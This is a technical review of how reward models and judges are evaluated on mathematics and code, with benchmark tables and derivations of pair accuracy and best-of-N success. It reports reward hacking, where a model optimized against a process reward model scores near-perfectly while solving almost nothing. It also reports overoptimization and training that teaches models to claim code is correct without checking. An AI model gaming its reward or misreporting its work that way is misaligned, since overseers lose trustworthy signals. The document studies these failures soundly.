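### Eight changes to step-by-step solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made eight kinds of changes to the problems and solutions in ProcessBench and measured how much the scores of two PRMs shifted. Both PRMs have 7 billion parameters and give scores between 0 and 1. The first four kinds of changes keep a solution's reasoning intact, so they should not affect a good PRM's scores. The other four add an unfounded assumption or alter the information the PRM is given about the question.

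| Change | Average score change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Average score change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Substitute a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
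| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly affected these PRMs, so they were much steadier than most of the ordinary reward models in the other tests. Not all PRMs are this steady. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions with changes that should not affect correctness, and each had different weaknesses. Changes of position affected Math-Shepherd most, reducing the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.15.

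The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Again, removing the question had a smaller effect than changing its numbers. For substituted questions, Tiwari's paper describes Skywork's PRM as reliably lowering its scores and Qwen's as mostly failing to, but the averages in the table suggest the opposite, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from that row.

In the row for unfounded assumptions, Skywork's PRM lowered its scores far less than Qwen's PRM did, but this may not be a failure. Qwen's developers trained their PRM to find wrong steps, while Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that the solution will succeed. In the example that Tiwari and colleagues print, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the solution then continues. Someone looking for the first wrong step should object to that sentence, but an assumption that no later step uses needn't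 reduce the solution's chance of success.

Tiwari and colleagues call PRMs "fluency detectors", which seems too strong because PRMs react sharply to changed numbers. The description fits better when a language model is optimized against a PRM. Tiwari and colleagues found that such a model can earn near-perfect scores while solving almost none of the problems.

### Consistency training and judges that reason first

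If the trouble is sensitivity to wording, developers can train against it directly. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each answer *y* in a training set as $\tilde{y}$, and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

Here *s* is the rating in the training data and α, which they set to 10, sets the weight given to consistency. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data fell from 86.6% on the original Reasoning pairs to 65.9% on the altered ones, while the consistency-trained model fell from 84.9% to 69.1%. The consistency-trained model was trained only on paraphrased conversations, so some of the benefit carried over to code, mathematics and very different kinds of changes. But its drop was still about three quarters as large as the ordinary model's, and a model can give two wordings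 of an answer the same score even if it can't detect whether the answer is right.

Judges that write out their reasoning first have made more progress, at least in mathematics. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compiles RM-Bench scores for many older reward models and newer judges. The table shows some of them, along with a judge from *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that was trained to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or stylistic before deciding. The scores are averages over all combinations of styles.

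| Model | How it reaches a verdict | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | single score | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27 billion) | single score | 54.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | judge | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version (7 billion) | reasons first | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| JudgeLRM (8 billion) | reasons first | 86.4 | 65.5 |
| RubricARROW (8 billion) | writes criteria first | 71.0 | 66.6 |
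| RightDiff (8 billion) | lists differences first | 75.9 | 63.2 |

ArmoRM, a small reward model, scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning section in 2024 but did only a little better than guessing on RM-Bench. JudgeLRM, which has the same number of parameters, scores almost 30 points higher on mathematics, so much of the weakness there was specific to models that must produce a score in one pass. The improvement on code is much smaller. Even RightDiff, whose training specifically discourages attention to style, gets only 63.2% on code, which suggests that style isn't the main obstacle on these programs.

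Results may differ between mathematics and code because a judge can use its reasoning to solve a mathematics problem itself and compare its answer with the two final answers, without finding the mistake in either solution. A program has no single answer to compare, so the judge has to trace it on inputs that happen to expose the bug. However, the newer judges in these comparisons are small and the large models date from 2024 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 could do much better on both mathematics and code.

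Reasoning before judging doesn't necessarily make a reward model's verdicts more consistent. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models, partly on paraphrased prompts, and found that ordinary scoring models combined accuracy and consistency better than generative judges did. However, that test concerns people's differing preferences, not correctness.

A written reason does not always support the verdict that follows it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on general preference data and rewarded it for the right final verdict, without checking its reasons. Its verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria it had listed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also trained its judgments on those criteria and its choice of criteria, verdict accuracy rose to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%.

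## What pair accuracy does and does not imply: the mathematics

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward does. The definition specifies the distribution of pairs, because the same reward model can be accurate on one kind of pair and inaccurate on another. According to the paper, benchmark scores may be misleading when the benchmark's answers differ from those the reward model evaluates in use.

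### What a minimal pair cancels

Imagine that a reward model's score is the sum of three parts:

$$r = u + b\,c + e.$$

The shared part *u* covers everything the reward model responds to that is the same in both halves of a minimal pair, such as the topic, the layout and the length. The bonus *b* goes only to correct solutions, so *c* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The noise *e* is random variation from one solution to the next. Subtracting the wrong solution's score from the correct one's removes *u*:

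$$r_c - r_w = b + e_c - e_w.$$

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent noise terms has standard deviation σ√2. The reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever the whole expression is above zero, so

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*.

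For illustration, suppose the bonus is 2, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.7, and the standard deviation of the shared part is 2. Pair accuracy is then Φ(2.02), or about 98%.

Now suppose the same reward model has to accept or reject single solutions to many different problems, and half of the solutions are correct. The shared part of the score no longer cancels. Wrong solutions have a mean score of 0 and correct ones a mean of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.7²) = 2.12. The best single threshold is 1, halfway between the two means, and it classifies Φ(1/2.12) = 68% of solutions correctly. The reward model is as sensitive to errors as before, but a wrong solution with an attractive layout can now score higher than a correct solution to some other problem.

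Pair accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, as long as the noise shrinks in proportion. If both are ten times smaller, pair accuracy is still 98%, but accept-or-reject accuracy drops to 52%. The reward model that gave the right sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47 would get full credit for that pair.

Training on pairs does not remove the part of *u* that comes from the problem, because adding the same constant to all of a problem's scores leaves the loss unchanged. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and questions whether a meaningful true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering when comparisons are the only source of information. Reward models trained on right-or-wrong labels are less prone to these constant offsets, because their loss depends on each solution's score on its own.

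Best-of-N compares answers to the same problem, so the problem's effect on the score still cancels, but the effect of how each solution is written does not. If half of the variance of the shared part in the invented example comes from the problem and half from the writing, the score difference between two separately written solutions has a standard deviation of 2.23, and pair accuracy is 81% instead of 98%. If all of the variance came from the writing, pair accuracy would be 75%. This could explain some of the drop from planted bugs to GPT-4o's own bugs. But three reward models fell to between 52% and 57% on those bugs. For accuracy to fall that low, the writing would need to affect scores much more than in this example, or the bonus would have to be smaller for natural errors, and only a smaller bonus would be a weakness at detecting the errors themselves.

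Real reward models do have a shared part. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. With the same fixed threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, because the stronger model's answers had been getting higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

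The shared part can sometimes help. On SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, Iyengar examined a language model that scored proposed repairs. The model scored a random correct repair above a random wrong one 75% of the time when both were for the same task, and 79% of the time when they could come from different tasks. Its average score was higher for tasks that the repair agent solved more often, which accounts for some of its apparent skill on the mixed comparison. The invented example leaves this out because it assumes that the shared part is unrelated to correctness.

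### One right answer against several wrong ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with nine wrong ones. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. RewardBench 2 uses three wrong answers.

To convert such a result into pair accuracy, take one problem and the score of its correct answer, and let *q* be the chance that a random wrong answer scores lower. If the *k* wrong answers are independent draws, the correct answer beats all of them with probability $q^k$. Averaging over problems gives the success rate *a* and the pair accuracy *p*:

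$$a = \mathbb{E}[q^k], \qquad p = \mathbb{E}[q].$$

Because *q* lies between 0 and 1, $q^k$ is never larger than *q*, so *a* is at most *p*. The average of the *k*-th powers is also at least as large as the *k*-th power of the average (Jensen's inequality), so $p^k \le a$. Together these give

$$a \;\le\; p \;\le\; a^{1/k}.$$

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. A score of 30% against nine wrong answers is compatible with any pair accuracy from 30% to 87.5%. At the low end, the reward model ranks the correct answer above every wrong answer on 30% of the problems and below every wrong answer on the rest. At the high end, it ranks the correct answer above each wrong answer with probability 0.875 on every problem, and 0.875⁹ is about 0.30. On RewardBench 2, the model with the best overall average in Malik and colleagues'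 main table scored 77.6% on mathematics, which is compatible with a pair accuracy from 77.6% to 91.9%.

A slightly looser bound holds even if the wrong answers are not independent draws, for example because each set contains one especially convincing mistake. Each time a reward model fails on a set, it loses at least one of the *k* comparisons. It therefore loses at least (1 − *a*)/*k* of all comparisons, and *p* is at most 1 − (1 − *a*)/*k*. This raises the two upper limits to 92.2% and 92.5%.

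By the same reasoning, a reward model with pair accuracy *p* must have an accuracy of at least 1 − 9(1 − *p*) against nine wrong answers if only the format changes. The *AceMath* paper lists results for the same reward models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and on RewardMATH, so we can check how much of each model's drop in accuracy the format could explain.

| Reward model | RewardBench pairs (%) | Lowest score against nine from the format alone (%) | Actual RewardMATH score (%) |
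|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 98.7 | 88.3 | 20.5 |
| InternLM2 (7 billion) | 94.9 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 73.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 63.7 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (7 billion) | 78.5 | 0 | 51.3 |

The format could explain the whole drop for Qwen's reward model and Skywork's process reward model (PRM), and most of the drop for AceMath-72B-RM. It could explain at most about 10 of the 78 points that ArmoRM lost, so at least about 68 must come from the change in the solutions. RewardMATH replaces the human-written correct solution with a rewrite by GPT-4, so ArmoRM probably relied heavily on the difference in style.

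Ties widen the differences between formats. A judge that rates every answer 7 out of 10 gets 0% on RewardMATH, where Kim and colleagues require the correct solution to score strictly higher than the incorrect ones. It gets 25% on RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties, and would get 50% on pairs if ties counted as half. Kim and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested as judges gave right and wrong solutions the same rating, and most scored close to zero. They acknowledged that their rule is fairly strict and added a more lenient measure, which averages one divided by the correct solution's rank, so second place earns half a point.

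### When correct solutions are rare

A pair test always contains one correct answer for every wrong one. When a language model attempts hard problems, wrong answers may outnumber correct ones by ten or a hundred to one.

Take an invented checker that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If it ranked pairs by these verdicts, with ties counting as half, its pair accuracy would be (1 + 0.95 − 0.10)/2 = 92.5%. Its results on 10,000 solutions depend on how many of them are correct:

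| Share of solutions that are correct | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptances that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 500 | 90 |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 900 | 51 |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 990 | 9 |

Suppose developers improved the checker until it accepted only 0.1% of wrong solutions. Its pair accuracy would rise by five points, to 97.4%. But if one solution in a hundred is correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct would rise from 9% to 91%. Small differences in pair accuracy near the top of the scale can therefore reflect large differences in how often accepted solutions are correct.

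Drawing more solutions doesn't remove this limit. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws *N* solutions to a problem and submits a random one of those the checker accepts. If *s* is the share of all solutions that the checker accepts and *m* is the share of acceptances that are right, then

$$\text{success} = m\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The expression in parentheses is the chance that the checker accepts at least one solution. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the success rate can never exceed *m*. If one solution in ten is correct, the invented checker succeeds 49% of the time after 16 attempts and never more than 51%, even though 64 attempts almost always include a correct solution.

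Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about unit tests that let some wrong programs through. They found that the best number of attempts is often below ten if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. When a language model can't solve a problem, each further attempt only adds another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If the tests accept 10% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is 88%.

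The false acceptance rate also depends on the source of the mistakes. Iyengar used the original HumanEval tests as a checker and a more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were actually wrong. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Perhaps the stronger model's programs failed only on unusual inputs that the original tests didn't cover. A false acceptance rate measured on planted bugs may likewise be too low for a strong programmer's mistakes.

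Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, eight language models judging MATH-500 answers accepted, on average, 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 53%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure reduced that rate by a quarter.

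### How best-of-N finds the checker's mistakes

Iyengar also gives a formula for best-of-N. If a share π of solutions is correct, the chance that best-of-N selects a correct one is

$$P_N = N\,\pi\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y)^{N-1}\bigr],$$

where *Y* is the score of a random correct solution and *H(Y)* is the chance that another solution scores lower. Any of the *N* solutions may be correct, and it wins if the other *N* − 1 all score below it. As *N* grows, only scores near the top of the range can win, and the success rate approaches the share of correct solutions among the top scorers.

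A reward model can select well among solutions to the same problem even if it often errs when accepting or rejecting them one at a time. In the bell-curve example, if the shared part depends only on the problem, nearly all of the highest-scoring solutions to any problem are correct. Best-of-N then keeps improving with more samples, even though the reward model is only 68% accurate when it judges solutions individually.

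Nor does high pair accuracy guarantee it. Take the earlier invented reward model that places one wrong solution in a hundred above every right one, and suppose that it ranks all other pairs correctly and that one solution in ten is correct. Its pair accuracy is 99%. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample has at least one correct solution and none of these deceptive ones, which happens with probability

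$$0.991^N - 0.891^N.$$

The first term is the chance that no deceptive solution appears, and the second is the chance that all *N* solutions are ordinary wrong ones. Success rises from 10% with one sample to 60% with 10 and 74% with 25, then falls to 40% with 100 and 7% with 300. Beyond about 25 samples, a correct solution is almost certainly present, so further sampling mostly raises the chance of drawing a deceptive one, which the reward model then picks. A test with 447 pairs would contain only four or five deceptive solutions.

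Iyengar reports results for Weaver, a scoring system that combines the outputs of many imperfect checkers. Weaver's top scores were reliable on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Its highest-scoring answer was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA it was correct on only about 43%, lower than with a single judge's verdict.

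Plotting a checker's acceptance rate for correct answers against its acceptance rate for wrong ones at every threshold describes the checker more fully than pair accuracy does. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that this curve, together with how well a language model's samples cover the good answers, determines exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one. For randomly drawn right and wrong answers, pair accuracy is the area under the curve. Two checkers with equal areas can have very different false acceptance rates at the strictest thresholds, which matter most when *N* is large.

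### Mutated programs judged one at a time

A code experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) has results that look much worse than the RewardBench scores, even though the errors are planted. Bottman and Oblomkov studied when training rewards teach a model to claim that a program is correct without being able to tell. They took the reference solutions in MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks, and used a program to change each one in a single place by swapping an operator, shifting a number by one or dropping a condition. They kept a changed program, called a mutant, only if it failed at least one hidden test that the original passed.

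One task is to compute the *n*-th term of an arithmetic progression with first term *a* and step *d*. The reference solution returns `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the mutant returns `a + (n - 2) * d`. For *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, the correct result is 9 and the mutant returns 7.

Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model one program at a time, along with its task description. The model had to classify the program as correct or buggy and, if buggy, provide an input on which it fails. The test set contained 337 mutants from 181 tasks and an equal number of correct programs. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a general coding model with 3 billion parameters, classified 62% of the mutants as buggy and 71% of the correct programs as correct. Only 61% of the failing inputs it proposed exposed a bug, so some of its correct verdicts probably had a wrong reason behind them. After fine-tuning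 on about a thousand examples, it classified 66% of the mutants and 80% of the correct programs correctly.

The rates before fine-tuning average 66.5%, while the best reward models of 2024 scored over 95% on RewardBench's hand-planted bugs. This difference is weak evidence of which models detect bugs better. The Qwen model was small and had not been trained as a reward model. It also had to give a yes-or-no verdict without being given the correct program alongside the mutant. An ordinary reward model also scores the two programs separately, but the test compares the two scores, which cancels the effect of whatever the programs have in common.

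Ranking the programs in each pair by the Qwen model's verdicts alone, with ties counted as half, would also give a pair accuracy of 66.5%. But a model may assign the mutant a slightly higher probability of being buggy even when it calls both programs correct, and comparing numerical scores would detect that. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, rates of 62% and 71% are compatible with a pair accuracy of about 73% if the two programs' scores are uncorrelated, and nearly 100% if they are almost perfectly correlated. One could find where the Qwen model lies in that range by recording the probability it assigns to the verdict "buggy" for each program and counting how often the mutant's is higher.

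## Ranking models' own wrong answers, and whether the ranking predicts use

RewardMATH uses the same competition problems as RewardBench's mathematics pairs but replaces the solutions. Kim and colleagues, who released it in October 2024, objected that people wrote the original correct solutions and a model wrote the wrong ones. The two look different because people skip steps. They also objected that each problem had only one wrong solution, which covers very few of the possible errors. Finally, they cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of the wrong solutions, are incorrect.

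In RewardMATH, each problem's correct solution is GPT-4's step-by-step rewrite of the human-written one, and its nine wrong solutions are failed attempts by several language models.

The models ranked differently on the new solutions. The 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, which had scored 95.1% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, ranked below a Beaver reward model that had been last on RewardBench. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 did best among the ordinary and process reward models, but it put the correct solution first on only 37.3% of the problems. Among the language models used as judges, only the GPT-4 family scored much above zero. Later reward models specialized in mathematics have reached almost 69%.

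RewardMATH scores also follow mathematical ability fairly closely. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compares eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds a correlation of 0.83 between how well they solve MATH problems and how well they judge RewardMATH solutions. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship.) The sample is small, but such a relationship would be hard to find in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the smallest Pythia model beat GPT-4 Turbo.

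A reward model could still improve its accuracy somewhat by recognizing GPT-4's style, because the correct solution is always a GPT-4 rewrite and most of the wrong ones are not.

### Questions that people had asked a chatbot

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used 183 unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, instead of the MATH problems, which had long been public. The questions range from middle-school physics and geometry to college-level calculus and combinatorics.

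These questions came without reference answers, so Malik's team had eight language models answer each one five times and took the most common answer as correct. A small model then sorted the responses into right and wrong, and the team checked every item by hand because automatic comparison often fails on differences in rounding, units or phrasing. This procedure probably removes many of the hardest questions, since the most common answer is least likely to be right where most models fail.

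Some of the natural errors are easy to see. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response is that it is acute and scalene. A wrong response is that it is obtuse, on the grounds that 80° is greater than 90°.

| Model | How it reaches a verdict | Mathematics (%; guessing gets 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 85.2 |
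| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | single score | 77.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | single score | 77.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | judge | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 74.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | single score | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | single score | 62.8 |

Skywork's newer Llama-based model has the best average over the benchmark's six sections, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher on mathematics. With 183 questions, the margins of error are about 6 points for Skywork's model and 4 for Gemini, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Malik and colleagues gave judges such as Gemini a small advantage by trying two prompts, one that showed all four answers together and one that asked for a separate rating of each, and reporting whichever worked better.

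These are the newest scores in the table, which covers models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only about one question in ten wrong, so the strongest judges of late 2026 can probably score only a little higher on this test.

Among ordinary reward models, the underlying language model mattered more for mathematics than size did. Malik's team trained their own reward models on the same mixture of preference data. A 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 69.9%. The Qwen models are strong at mathematics, so this fits the correlation on RewardMATH between solving problems and judging solutions.

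The benchmark's factuality section contains both natural errors and errors that a model was instructed to make. Malik and colleagues built trial versions that each contained only one kind, and reward models did worse on the natural errors. The researchers concluded that reward models are good at noticing errors made on instruction.

### Programs that models wrote

RewardBench 2 has no code section, so the evidence on programs comes from other tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes a set of short Python tasks called MBPP-Plus. Four language models each wrote 32 programs per task, and the team used unit tests to determine which were correct. They dropped most tasks on which a model was almost always right or almost always wrong. They drew pairs from the remaining tasks, each with one correct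 and one incorrect program by the same model.

OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, ranked 74% of these pairs correctly, the highest score of the reward models and judges tested. Most of the others scored close to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ArmoRM both scored 54%, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 49%. On MATH problems, with pairs drawn the same way, Claude scored 86% and ArmoRM 71%.

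Even the 74% may overstate how well OffsetBias finds bugs. Frick's team included a baseline that, judging by its name, prefers the more verbose answer. It scored 31% on the MBPP-Plus pairs, so a rule that always chose the shorter answer would score about 69%. Only OffsetBias scored higher. Its developers trained it on data meant to remove common biases, which may have made it less biased toward long answers than the other models. On MATH the baseline scored 50%, so choosing by length would not help there.

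MBPP-Plus tasks are about as simple as the HumanEval problems behind RewardBench's code pairs, so task difficulty can't explain much of ArmoRM's drop from at least 92% on hand-planted bugs to 54% on MBPP-Plus. However, Frick's team did select tasks that the programming model sometimes failed.

A third kind of bug helps to narrow down the cause. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, assembled about 4,800 pairs of incorrect and correct programs, mostly written by people. About half come from submissions to programming contests and a sixth from bug fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Roughly one in eight is a hand-planted HumanEvalPack bug. Six reward models appear both there and in PPE:

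| Reward model | Buggy and correct programs, *Themis* (%) | Models' own MBPP-Plus programs, PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 68 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 82.1 | 62 |
| InternLM2 (20 billion) | 81.4 | 58 |
| OffsetBias (8 billion) | 79.8 | 74 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | 79.6 | 54 |
| InternLM2 (7 billion) | 79.3 | 44 |

Most of the bugs in the middle column were not planted, yet all six models score about 80% or more. Fixing a programmer's mistake often leaves most of the program unchanged, so many of these pairs are probably close to minimal pairs. In PPE the two programs are separate attempts, which suggests that part of the drop comes from the programs being less alike, not from the bugs being accidental. Part of it may also come from bugs that show up only on unusual inputs. Paul and colleagues report that most reward models can't distinguish a correct program from a model-written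 one that passes most but not all of the tests. However, that part of their collection has only 37 pairs, so a model that guesses could easily score anywhere from 34% to 66%.

Paul's team also found that most existing reward models did substantially worse on the GitHub fixes than on contest programs, and that HumanEvalPack had become so easy that it no longer separated good reward models from mediocre ones. The team's largest reward model scored 94.3% on the whole collection, but it had trained on the same kinds of contest programs and GitHub fixes, though the GitHub fixes came from different repositories.

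### Harder programs and stronger judges

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions that some of the best programming models of the time wrote for contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Unit tests again provided the labels. The code-generation part has 2,103 pairs of programs. Other parts ask judges to choose between two repairs of a faulty program or two proposed test cases. Jiang's team showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

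| Model | How it reaches a verdict | New programs (%) | Repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasons first | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasons first | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasons first | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | short explanation | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | short explanation | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | single score | 57.8 | 51.5 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | single score | 54.0 | 45.6 |

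AceCodeRM is a reward model trained on correct and incorrect programs. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.5% on Paul's collection but only 54% on these new programs. Qwen3-8B scored 17 points higher. It is about the same size and has no special training as a judge, but it can reason at length before it answers.

Accuracy on code falls when the bugs are a model's own mistakes. Ordinary reward models fall nearly to chance, while strong reasoning judges lose much less. The drop also depends on which model wrote the program. Across twelve judges, average accuracy was 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A likely reason is that a pair exists only if the programmer model solved the problem on some attempts and failed on others, and for a stronger programmer those are harder problems. Favoritism toward one model's style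 doesn't explain the differences, because the same model wrote both programs in each pair. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy on one model's errors may learn little about its accuracy on a better model's errors.

Jiang and colleagues sorted their pairs into easy, medium and hard, but these labels can't show how much a pair's difficulty affects scores. They called a pair hard if few of the leading judges got it right, so low scores on the hard pairs partly follow from the definition.

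Removing the comments from the programs lowered the judges' average accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%, and giving them the programmer's whole response, with its explanations, raised it to 71.4%. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points.

*Themis* found that ordinary scoring models judge code better than models that write out their reasoning, and *CodeJudgeBench* found the reverse. The rating format explains much of this apparent disagreement. The judges in *Themis* rated one program at a time, while those in *CodeJudgeBench* saw both programs in a pair. When *CodeJudgeBench* also tried separate ratings from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in ties. Qwen3-14B ranked 45.5% of the pairs correctly, ranked 7.6% incorrectly, and tied on 46.9%. It was right on 86% of the pairs it didn't tie, but a test that counts ties as failures would give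 it 45.5%. Some judges in *Themis* score below 50%, which suggests that ties counted against them.

### Patches to real projects

In repository work, a programming agent reads a bug report, explores a large codebase and proposes a patch. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict from the full record of such an attempt whether the patch will pass the project's tests. Its score is the probability of answering "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

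They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, with 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks. When they varied the mix of training data, the reward model trained on the best mix scored a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 81% of the time on attempts by a smaller agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and 76% on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. These comparisons mix attempts at different tasks, so a reward model can do better by recognizing easy tasks, as Iyengar's scorer did.

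This level of accuracy is still useful. Choosing the best of 32 attempts with the finished reward model raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for the smaller agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger one. When the reward model was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, the results sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single failed attempt with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over a correct one.

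The labels in these tests are imperfect too. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. A reward model that correctly rejected such a patch would lose credit.

Later collections could support a harder test. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a fixed set of eight GPT-5.4 nano patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, intended for comparing ways of choosing among the same candidates. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is much larger, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. It is meant for evaluating software tests, but a reward model could rank the same patches.

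### Which tests predict best-of-N results

Developers usually care more about whether a reward model will pick good answers or train a good language model than about its benchmark score. For best-of-N, the evidence is fairly encouraging. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on 16 answers per prompt from a weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and other tasks. A reward model's average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose. The mathematics section predicted results on mathematics and code especially well, which partly makes up for RewardBench 2 having no code section.

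Malik's team chose the weak model deliberately. They also tried stronger ones, but too many of those models' 16 answers were correct for the reward model's choice among them to make much difference, and a reward model's results on one task no longer predicted its results on another. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether RewardBench 2 predicts how well a reward model selects among a strong model's attempts at problems that are hard for that model.

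Jiang's results give some reason for doubt. In one experiment, a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but only 42% on its own. In PPE, too, many reward models chose worse MBPP-Plus programs as the number of candidates grew.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined which features of a test make it predictive. Overoptimization means that the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers stops improving or gets worse. To measure it, Kim's team had a language model write 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem in their set, and followed both the reward model's score and the true accuracy as the selection became stricter. They fitted a curve to each and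 defined

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here *f* is the true quality curve, *g* is the curve of the reward model's scores, and *x* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones, up to a maximum of *k*. If the curves coincide, γ is 0, and if *g* is 30% above *f* throughout, γ is 0.3.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so a test that predicts γ with less computation would be valuable. Kim's team built 16 versions of a mathematics test and ran 14 reward models on them. The table gives r², the square of the correlation between test score and γ, for solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

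| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
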